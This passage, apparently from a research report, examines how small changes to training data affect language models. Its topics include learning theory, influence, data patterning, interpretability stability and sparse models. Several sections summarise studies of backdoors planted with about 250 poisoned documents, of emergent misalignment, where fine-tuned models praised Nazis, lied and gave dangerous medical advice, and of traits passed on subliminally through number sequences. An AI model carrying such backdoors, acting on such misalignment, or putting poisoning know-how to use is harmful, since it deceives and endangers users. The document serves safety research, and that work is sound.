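Several experiments with language models seem to show that a tiny change in the training data can greatly change a model's behaviour. One explanation is that training is discontinuous, so behaviour can jump however small the change in the data. Another is that training is continuous but very steep, so the effect is large but would shrink to nothing as the change did. The change may also look tiny only because of how we measured it, for instance by reading the data and seeing nothing wrong. Limiting sensitivity could help if training is steep, but if the measure is misleading, developers first need a better way to tell which datasets are close.

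### A steep switch between two solutions

Singular learning theory's competition between a simple solution and a complex one, described earlier, is a clear example of a steep but continuous switch. The theory's Bayesian learner gives each setting of the parameters a probability roughly proportional to e^(−n × average loss), where n is the number of training examples. The probability of a whole solution depends on its loss L and on how many nearby settings do almost as well. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of L shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ. The exponent λ, called the *learning coefficient*, is the theory's measure of complexity. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) explains that, for an ordinary statistical model with a single best setting, λ is half the number of parameters. It can be much smaller in a neural network, where many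 settings compute the same function.

Settings whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n get little probability. The total for the solution is therefore about e^(−nL)·n^(−λ), and the learner prefers the solution with the lower value of

n·L + λ·ln n.

Suppose a simple solution has loss 0.10 and λ = 2, and a complex one has loss 0.09 and λ = 10:

| Training examples | Simple solution | Complex solution |
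|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 159.1 |
| 7,090 | 726.7 | 726.8 |
| 20,000 | 2,019.8 | 1,899.0 |

The preference switches to the complex solution near n = 7,090. At that size, changing a few examples can have as much effect as adding many. If the gap in average loss rises from 0.010 to 0.011, the odds in favour of the complex solution rise by a factor of e^7.09, or about 1,200. Replacing seven examples has roughly this effect if each replacement adds 1 to the gap between the two solutions' losses on that example.

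The switch is still continuous. The first replacement lowers the probability of the simple solution from 50% to 27%, the second to 12% and the third to 5%. No single replacement of this kind can change the probability by more than 25 percentage points. With seven million examples instead of 7,090, that limit would be the same and a learner at its threshold would be just as sensitive, because the odds depend on the total loss, not the average. But anyone who draws only one model from this distribution gets one solution or the other, so the result can look like a jump.

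Gradient descent doesn't weigh solutions in this way, as the earlier example of a loss with two minima showed. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) call the link between the Bayesian theory and gradient descent the main theoretical gap in their approach. Wang and Murfet treat the link as a hypothesis with some experimental support. The formula can still suggest which solutions compete and which examples favour each one.

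### Influence that peaks or changes sign

The same theory predicts that an example's influence can change sharply while a network is learning. The Bayesian influence function depends on whether the losses on a training example and a test question rise and fall together. When the learner is undecided between two solutions, switching between them changes both losses at once. This adds

p(1 − p) × (difference in training loss) × (difference in test loss)

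to their covariance, where p is the probability of one solution and each difference is between the average losses under the two solutions. If both losses are 2 lower under the complex solution, the extra term is 1 at p = 0.5 but only 0.04 at p = 0.99. If the test loss is 2 higher under the complex solution instead, the term is −1 at p = 0.5. That may outweigh the covariance within each solution and reverse the sign of the influence.

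Lee, Smith and colleagues tested these predictions on a small two-layer network that learns the features of animals and plants. It learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. The dog example at first helps the network learn about sparrows, since both are animals, but hinders that learning once the network begins to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog showed a similar pattern. Removing an example for only a short part of training had the largest effect when the example's estimated influence was at its peak.

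Similar changes appeared in the Pythia language models. Very early in training, examples of opening delimiters, such as left brackets, helped the models predict closing ones, and vice versa. As the models learned to tell the two apart, these examples soon began to make those predictions worse.

These sharp changes happen as training proceeds, so they aren't evidence that the final model depends discontinuously on the data. They do show a weakness in most distances between datasets, which ignore the order of the examples. Such a distance is zero when two datasets contain the same examples in a different order, even though an example may help at one stage of training and harm at another. A single score for the whole run can also hide opposite effects that cancel, although Lee, Smith and colleagues accept that it may still predict the total effect correctly.

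### Using the data to choose a solution

If a network's internal structure responds smoothly to its data, a developer can work backwards from a desired structure to the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet call this *patterning*. They estimate how quickly each measure of internal structure responds to extra weight on each kind of data, and collect these rates in a matrix χ. For a small change dh in the data, the change in structure is

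dμ = χ·dh.

They then choose a target change in behaviour, dμ, and find the smallest change in the data, dh, that produces it. For example, suppose a measure of behaviour rises by 3 for each unit of weight added to one kind of data and by 4 for each unit added to another. The smallest change that raises the measure by 1 adds 0.12 to the first weight and 0.16 to the second, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. The method extrapolates in a straight line, so it should work only where the response is smooth.

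Wang and Murfet first targeted the *induction circuit*, a group of components that lets a language model continue a repeated sequence. After "the cat" has appeared once, the circuit helps the model predict "cat" the next time it sees "the". They identified the tokens most closely tied to this circuit in a model with three million parameters, then retrained the model with the loss on those tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four seeds for each. The circuit almost never formed with a multiplier of 0, and it formed earlier and became stronger with 2 or 4. These changes were in the predicted direction, but four widely spaced multipliers are too few to show whether the circuit's response was smooth in between.

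The second experiment tested which of two rules networks learned. The networks had to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not, but the training data contained no strings with equal numbers of left and right brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the left and right brackets. Testing it on the missing strings shows which rule it learned, because a network that only counts accepts them all.

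| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Each figure is an average over 100 networks. With the extra "almost nested" strings, all 100 learned to count. Both rules give the same answers on the added strings, so a developer who looked only at the labels would have no reason to expect the strings to have this effect. Individual networks tend to learn one rule or the other, so the average can change gradually even though a particular network switches completely.

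The theory correctly predicted the direction of both shifts but was wrong about the cause of the second. Wang and Murfet had designed the "almost equal" strings to make counting more complex, but the strings made both rules simpler, especially nesting. The researchers suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a straight-line approximation.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

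Koh and Liang expected attacks on training data to become harder as datasets grow. The stability bound for convex models supports this, since it shrinks as 1/n. But in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned samples needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. They planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In the main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

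They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they trained each combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. As a control, they gave each model the same prompts without the trigger.

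The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by the rise in *perplexity*, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the successful attacks caused rises of more than 200.

The formula for the Bayesian learner offers one possible explanation of how clean data could fail to dilute the poison, though Souly and colleagues don't use it. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so models with and without the backdoor have about the same loss on them, however many there are. Suppose each poisoned document lowers the backdoored model's loss by g relative to the other model's, and the backdoor adds c to the model's complexity. The learner then favours the backdoored model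 once the number of poisoned documents exceeds c·ln n / g. Raising n from 6 billion tokens to 260 billion, the range in the experiment, raises this threshold by only 17%, whereas an attacker who needed a fixed share of the data would need 43 times as many documents. The argument leaves out differences in model size and the differences between Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

The share of poisoned data is therefore a misleading measure of distance for this kind of behaviour, and the number of poisoned documents is a better one. Training is also sensitive by that measure. If we score failure as 0 and success as 1, 250 documents cause the whole rise from 0 to 1, so any valid bound must allow a change of at least 0.004 per document. A bound that shrank as 1/n would be more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, and the experiment shows that if it were just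 large enough for the smallest model, it would be too small for the largest. But the experiment tested no doses between 100 and 250 documents, so the results can't distinguish a jump from a steep rise.

A poisoned model writes normal text unless the trigger is present, so an ordinary test would miss the one input on which it differs completely from a clean model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. However, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training. More complicated behaviours may require more poisoned documents.

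### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Emergent misalignment seems to be an even clearer case of a small change with a large effect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls from the original study that did not have this effect, one using secure code and the other using insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

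In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment. They generated 6,000 questions, with correct and incorrect answers, in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. In every subject, fine-tuning on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment and fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. The results came from three training runs per dataset, each with a different random seed. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

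These datasets are small only in comparison with pretraining data. Every fine-tuning example was bad, so if we count replaced examples, switching from good answers to bad ones is the largest change possible. The effect spread surprisingly far beyond the subject of the data. One explanation, from research described in *Follow the Gradient*, is that a general tendency towards misbehaviour fits the bad examples with a lower loss than a narrow rule does, and is also more stable. Wang and colleagues found a related direction, which they call a "toxic persona", in GPT-4o's internal activity. Adding this direction made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

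Varying the share of bad examples gives a better test of sensitivity. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They tested the models on eight open-ended questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code. Using three seeds per mixture, they found these rates of misaligned answers:

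| Model and test | 20% insecure code | 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary questions | Below 0.4% | Below 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, with code formatting | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, ordinary questions | Below 2.1% | Below 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1, with code formatting | 31.2% | 43.3% |

On ordinary questions, both models gave almost no misaligned answers until insecure code exceeded 90% of the data, although both became broadly misaligned when all the data was insecure code. With the formatting instruction, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers at 20% insecure code was already close to its rate at 90%. The share of insecure code at which misalignment rises steeply therefore depends on the measurement φ. A developer who tested only ordinary questions could conclude that a mixture with 20% insecure code was safe, when the model had learned to misbehave in a narrower set of situations.

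Averages also hid irregular changes on individual questions. On some questions, misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain share of insecure code, and on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check that this wasn't noise, the researchers trained models with six random seeds at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap. A straight-line prediction would fail on such questions. The abrupt changes may still be steep but continuous rises between the shares tested.

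In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The researchers also retested the educational control and found that GPT-4.1 did become misaligned after this training, but only when the test questions contained cues from the training requests.

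Other studies find that the strength of the effect varies a great deal:

- *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates between 16.67% and 35.00% across several models and subjects.
- *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that, among Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, insecure code has this effect only in versions specialised for programming.
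- *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) finds that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the worst ones differ between models.

Fine-tuning may cause misalignment even without harmful training data. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on unusual but harmless preferences. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned. After training on scatological preferences, the rate was 4.52%. Both rates are similar to the 4.01% that other researchers had reported for training on malicious code.

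Incidental features of the data can also affect behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment that alternated between training a model on good and bad financial advice. At first, the realigned model seemed to resist becoming misaligned again, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the experiment corrected for this difference, the bad advice could misalign the model again. The subject of a dataset and its share of harmful answers are therefore not enough to predict its effect.

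### Data that look harmless

People are unreliable judges of how different two datasets are. Koh and Liang's alteration to a training photograph was invisible to a person but greatly changed the input to the network's final layer. They trained only that layer, and its loss is convex, so their result is not evidence that training a deep network is discontinuous.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered a similar problem in language models, called *subliminal learning*. They had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generate sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than a control student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

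Cloud and colleagues' theory is that, under suitable conditions, a student with the same starting parameters as its teacher moves towards the teacher when it learns from the teacher's outputs. In a toy model with two parameters, a and b, the number output is a + b and the preference for owls is b. Both parameters start at 0, and the teacher has a = 0 and b = 0.1. The student learns only to match the teacher's number output of 0.1, and gradient descent splits the change equally, giving a = b = 0.05. The student now reproduces the teacher's number output and has acquired half of its preference for owls. If the student's number output were a − b instead, training it to match the same 0.1 would give b = −0.05, and its preference would fall.

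A shared starting point makes this transfer much stronger, but newer evidence indicates that it isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested pairs of Pythia models with 160 million parameters, using many different training settings. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how far these students exceeded their matched controls:

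| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The preferences also passed between models of different sizes and architectures. The transfer of other traits may depend more on the teacher and student sharing a base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student with the same base model as its teacher picked up skill at counting letters from the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

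The numbers look harmless, but they differ statistically from ordinary numbers. Tang and colleagues took sequences from a neutral model and replaced each number with a random one, drawn according to how often the biased teacher used it. In Pythia models, these sequences produced 40% to 92% of the effect, although they contained none of the teacher's patterns from one number to the next. In OLMo models, they produced 5% to 36%. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an earlier finding that much of the effect comes from a small set of tokens at which teachers with different traits would make different predictions. Ignoring those tokens during training mostly removed the effect.

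A distance based on these statistics would put the biased and neutral datasets further apart than a reader would. The student also changes gradually. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student's internal activity became steadily more aligned with the teacher's trait over the first 1,000 training steps, while a control's alignment stayed near 0.1. Subliminal learning is therefore mainly a problem of measuring the distance between datasets, and these experiments provide no evidence of a discontinuity.

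Subliminal learning can be very sensitive to details. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned a Qwen student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. In one setting, 22.0% of the student's answers about animals mentioned wolves when an opening instruction identified the student as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. The figure rose to 75.8% when the instruction instead named Claude, made by Anthropic, in both training and testing. The effect also varied much more with the random seed used to generate the numbers than with the training seed, so two samples from the same teacher could have quite different effects.

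Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile result of fine-tuning with LoRA, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of a small added set. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect when they trained all the parameters of a small Pythia model. So it is not limited to LoRA, though a result from one training procedure may not hold for another.

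### Alignment training with narrow effects

Developers often have the opposite problem, because a large amount of carefully chosen data may change a model's behaviour only in situations like those in training. For example, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models with emergent misalignment on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation, and the models still misbehaved when a question contained cues related to code. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove emergent misalignment completely on their tests. The two studies used different data and tests, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the Dubiński study suggests that a repair can look complete because the tests resemble the new training data more than the old.

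Anthropic has reported similar problems with its Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training on cases similar to a test of misbehaviour improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better, reducing the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

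Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that current safety training creates shallow structures in a model, which may be more fragile in new situations than the structures behind its abilities. This may be partly because a model can fit examples of good behaviour either by becoming better behaved in general or by learning to behave well only in cases like those examples. If both solutions have the same training loss, the Bayesian theory predicts that the simpler one will win, whichever the developer intended. Adding more examples of the same kind wouldn't change the result, but adding examples on which the narrow solution does badly would.

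## Whether explanations survive retraining

Behavioural tests can miss a tendency that appears only in unusual situations, so some researchers look inside the model for the causes of its behaviour. They usually explain it in terms of *features* or *circuits*. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as legal language. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that together perform a task. A developer who found a feature that becomes active when a model deceives users could build a monitor for it.

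Finding such an explanation takes a lot of work, and developers retrain their models often. Suppose an investigation shows that a circuit produces a certain behaviour in one version of a model. This helps with the next version only if the circuit is still there, the developer can recognise it, and it still produces the behaviour. Regular behaviour doesn't guarantee any of this, because two networks can give the same answers but compute them differently. The interpretability argument therefore requires the training map to be stable in a measurement φ of internal structure, such as how much removing the circuit changes the behaviour.

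An explanation can change because the training data changed, because the seed changed, or because the explanation method gives different results even on the same model. Any comparison between two models includes the method's own variation, so it makes sense to measure that first.

### Explaining the same model twice

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train on a model's internal activity. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then treat each direction as a candidate feature and look at which texts activate it.

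In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the model and the data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. They paired up the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. About 42% of features were shared between autoencoders with about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, and 30% between autoencoders with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia 160M, about 35% of features appeared in just one.

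Some of the unshared features had convincing explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to short fragments inside longer words. A developer who retrained both the model and the autoencoder might conclude that the new model had lost the legal feature, but a feature can also disappear when only the autoencoder is retrained.

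*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement across 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group reappeared in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction of the model's activity and its next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so the 75% doesn't contradict the 30%.

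Circuits have a similar problem. To find one, researchers alter the input, for example by swapping a name, and estimate how much of the effect passes through each connection in the network. They average these scores over many examples and keep the strongest connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this on three fixed language models and three simple tasks, changing only the examples used for the search. They measured overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

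| Change to the examples | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same set | 0.561 |
| A new set of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Two circuits of 20 connections each have an overlap of 0.54 if they share 14 of them. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose an overlap of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and the average here is well below that.

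The search settings mattered even more. In a task where the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, changing two settings replaced a circuit of 28 connections with one of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Each circuit on its own disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs, so this measure of accuracy gives little reason to prefer either.

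Other circuits are much easier to find again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three searches for a circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things, using different seeds and examples, gave overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0. Researchers therefore have to check how reliable the method is for each task before using it to compare models.

### A new seed

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked whether separate training runs with the same architecture and data produce the same attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a language model draws on. They trained small GPT-style models from scratch, using 50 seeds for most designs and five for the largest, which had 124 million parameters. They then gave the models identical prompts and matched each head with the most similar one in the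 same layer of each of the other runs.

In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. In the deeper layers, unstable heads also tended to influence the output more than the other heads in their layer. This is the opposite of what Gerasimov and colleagues found for autoencoder features, so parts that vary between runs may still be important.

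Sometimes the explanations differ because the models work differently. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies a small transformer that can solve its task with any of three induction circuits, and the starting parameters influence which one it learns. Two researchers who each studied a different seed could correctly describe different circuits.

Descriptions of a model's behaviour can hold across training runs more reliably than descriptions of its parts. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which language models do worse than chance at completing a sentence with the right name, because they favour a name that has already appeared twice. The dip occurred in all nine versions of Pythia 160M that the researchers tested, which differed in seed, data order or starting parameters. Replacing the second mention of the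 repeated name with a different name improved performance in every version. The explanation based on the repeated name therefore held across runs, but this experiment didn't compare the circuits responsible.

### Changed training data

There is little direct evidence on whether explanations survive retraining on changed data, although this case matters most for the argument. Most studies hold the training data fixed. A good experiment would train models on the original data and on slightly altered data, with several seeds for each, and compare their circuits. Few researchers, if any, seem to have done this with language models.

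Wang and Murfet's patterning experiments come close to testing whether explanations survive retraining. They show that reweighting certain tokens can promote or prevent the induction circuit, but the researchers chose the tokens for that purpose, and an ordinary update to a dataset might not affect the circuit. Encouragingly, the "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o affected misbehaviour both before and after fine-tuning, so that feature kept a similar role even though the model's behaviour had changed drastically.

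*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows OLMo-2-1B through pretraining, including a late switch to curated text. It measures *reuse*, which is roughly how much of a circuit recurs across almost all examples of a task. After the switch, reuse rose from at most 15% to at least 30% on a multiple-choice task about colours, but fell from at least 19% to 7% on a task about names. The late data may have reorganised how the model does these tasks, though the step size fell at the same time. Reuse compares examples within one model, so these figures don't measure how many components survived the switch.

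Until someone tests this directly, results for new seeds are a rough guide to retraining from scratch. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit of one starting weight altered predictions about as much as changing the seed. A small change in the data could disturb the model's internals just as much. Fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model probably preserves more of the internals, because the runs begin with the same features and circuits.

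### Models that people can read directly

One way to avoid unreliable explanation methods is to train a model simple enough to read. A *decision tree*, for example, classifies each case through a series of yes-or-no tests. But a tree's structure can be very sensitive to its training data.

Suppose a bank has records of 100 loans and wants to predict which borrowers will repay. Asking about income classifies 80 of them correctly, and asking about home ownership classifies 79. A procedure that builds a decision tree by picking the most accurate question first puts income at the top. Then someone corrects the label of one borrower whom only the income question had classified correctly. Income drops to 79, home ownership rises to 80, and the top question changes. The new tree divides the borrowers into different groups, so every question further down may change too. It might make almost the same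 predictions as the old tree, but anyone who had concluded that income was the deciding factor would have to reconsider.

A *sparse* linear model, which gives most features a weight of zero, is also easy to read. The usual way to train one is the *Lasso*, which adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights. Suppose a hospital predicts illness from two thermometers, A and B, each recording 1 for a fever and 0 for none. For 1,000 ill patients, both record a fever. One more patient is healthy, but thermometer B wrongly records a fever. The Lasso minimises

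Σ(label − θ_A·x_A − θ_B·x_B)² + 20(|θ_A| + |θ_B|).

For the 1,000 ill patients, only the sum of the two weights matters, and the best sum is 0.99. Any weight on B makes the healthy patient's prediction worse, so the solution is θ_A = 0.99 and θ_B = 0. If we replace this patient with a healthy one for whom A gave the false reading, the weights swap to θ_A = 0 and θ_B = 0.99.

A penalty on the squared weights, 20(θ_A² + θ_B²), gives a different result. It favours sharing the weight, so the solution is about 0.507 and 0.483, and replacing the patient merely exchanges these two numbers. Here is how far each weight moves, with the penalty raised in proportion to the data in the second row:

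| Ill patients | Lasso | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.0025 |

More data makes the squared penalty more stable but doesn't help the Lasso. The squared-penalty model always uses both thermometers, so it is harder to interpret. With hundreds of overlapping features, it would spread small weights over all of them.

### Why sparse algorithms can't be uniformly stable

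Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, proved that this conflict is general. Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, sets out the conditions in full. The theorem covers algorithms that choose a weight for each feature and rank the possible solutions in a reasonable way:

- If two solutions both ignore a feature, changing that feature's values doesn't affect which of them ranks higher.
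- Adding an example that a solution predicts perfectly never lowers its rank.
- Adding a feature that is always zero leaves the ranking the same.
- The algorithm treats all features alike, so reordering them only reorders the weights.

The theorem uses a weak definition of sparsity, which requires only that when two features are identical throughout the training data, at least one of the algorithm's best solutions leaves one of them out. The theorem also assumes that datasets with duplicated features are possible.

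The proof resembles the thermometer example. It starts with any dataset and copies all the features, so that a solution can use either the originals or the copies. It then adds one example, labelled 0, in which the originals are all zero and the copies aren't. The solution that uses the originals predicts this example perfectly, so it is still among the best. Without the example, the solution that uses the copies is equally good, and it can be badly wrong on the example. Removing this example can therefore change the loss by as much as the largest error the algorithm could make on any example labelled 0, using the original number of features. That error doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so the algorithm has no useful uniform stability.

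Two qualities that people want from an explanation therefore conflict. It should mention few features, so that they can understand it, and it should stay the same when the data barely change. But uniform stability is a worst-case requirement, and many datasets don't contain near-duplicates. *Generalization Bounds for High-dimensional M-estimation under Sparsity Constraint* (2020) proves that the choice of features is stable with high probability if, among other conditions, the signal is strong enough. Another option is to drop the theorem's condition that the algorithm treat features alike. If the hospital raised the penalty on thermometer B from 20 to 25, the Lasso would choose A whichever healthy patient was in the data, but the preference for A would come from the hospital rather than the evidence.

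### Explaining what good models share

One reply is that the explanation was too detailed. Both Lasso solutions predict illness from fever, so that description still holds after the change of patient, even though the thermometer used changes.

Something similar may be true of autoencoder features. Suppose one autoencoder learns the directions (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). No pair has a cosine above 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 finds no shared features, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in GPT-2 lie largely in spaces that reappear across runs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) similarly claims that the features of models trained with different seeds match only after a suitable rotation.

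Circuits can also be more alike in their effects than in their connections. *CircuitSteer* (2026) varied the examples used to find circuits in Gemma-2-2B, and the connections in the resulting circuits overlapped by only 0.58 to 0.77. But the *steering vectors* built from each circuit, which change a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity, had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits found from different inputs to Pythia models share a core of connections that closes more than 99% of the performance gap.

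However, a coarser explanation can leave out the detail that matters for safety. A doctor who knows only that the model predicts illness from fever can't tell what it will predict when the thermometers disagree. If only B records a fever, one Lasso solution predicts 0 and the other 0.99. Monitoring has the same problem in practice, because a monitor has to track a specific direction. If features match only after a rotation, the developer has to work out that rotation for each new model.

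### Describing all the good models

Another reply is to study the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best, instead of treating one model as the answer. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) argues that describing the whole set represents uncertainty more accurately and gives more robust estimates of which variables matter. When the set is large, it often includes an interpretable model that is as accurate as any other.

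In the hospital's original data, moving all the weight from A to B raises the average squared error by less than 0.001. A Rashomon set with a margin of 0.001 therefore contains both one-thermometer models and every split between them. An analyst can report that the combined weight is close to 0.99 and that the data do little to determine how it is divided. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) proposes presenting such results readably by listing several stable models and marking the features that can substitute for one another.

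Nobody can list the Rashomon set of a large language model. Training with several seeds gives a small sample, but each extra run is expensive, and the sample may miss a rare solution that behaves dangerously.

### Making the features more stable

Researchers can also make the explanation method more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new autoencoder with those that recurred most often. After brief training, it reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder, and its features were more stable. This makes explanations of a fixed model more consistent, but it can't preserve a feature that a retrained model doesn't have.

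Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, argues for constraining the model itself. Training rewards correct outputs and leaves the internals largely arbitrary. Even a model's gradient with respect to its input, which many explanations rely on, can be arbitrary. For example, the functions x and x + sin(2πx) agree at every whole number, where their slopes are 1 and about 7.3. Srinivas reports that training a model to respond smoothly to its input makes these gradients more meaningful, and suggests looking for similar constraints on features. Smoothness with respect to the input doesn't make the training map smooth, but Bali and colleagues found that *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights during training, made attention heads substantially more consistent between seeds.

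### Stable explanations can be false

Rerunning an analysis won't expose an error that the method makes every time. A method that gave the same explanation for every model, for example, would be perfectly stable but usually wrong, and real methods can come close to this. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random, untrained parameters still yielded features with plausible explanations. Méloux and colleagues warn of "dead salmon" artefacts, named after a brain-scanning study that appeared to detect activity in a dead fish.

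Intervening on the model gives better evidence. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* tests its explanation by disabling the 20 connections that the search ranked highest in GPT-2, which reduced accuracy on the task to 1.9%. The researchers also tried many other sets of 20 highly ranked connections, and the most damaging set left accuracy at 87%. A developer who has explained an old version of a model can repeat this kind of test on the new one, which takes much less work than searching for the circuit again. If disabling the same connections no longer affects the behaviour, the old explanation doesn't apply to the new model.

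## Methods that limit sensitivity, and what they cost

Experiments can hardly establish that a training procedure is stable. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2023) describes a proof of this by Kim and Barber, which covers tests where the tester can retrain as often as they like but can't inspect how the procedure works. Suppose a procedure counts as stable if removing one training example noticeably changes a new prediction at most 1% of the time, and the test wrongly passes an unstable procedure at most 5% of the time. If the tester has only as much data as one training run uses, and assumes nothing about the data or the procedure, the test will recognise a stable procedure at most 5.05% of the time. A developer who wants a guarantee of stability therefore has to build it into training or derive it from the details of the procedure.

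### Clipping gradients and adding noise

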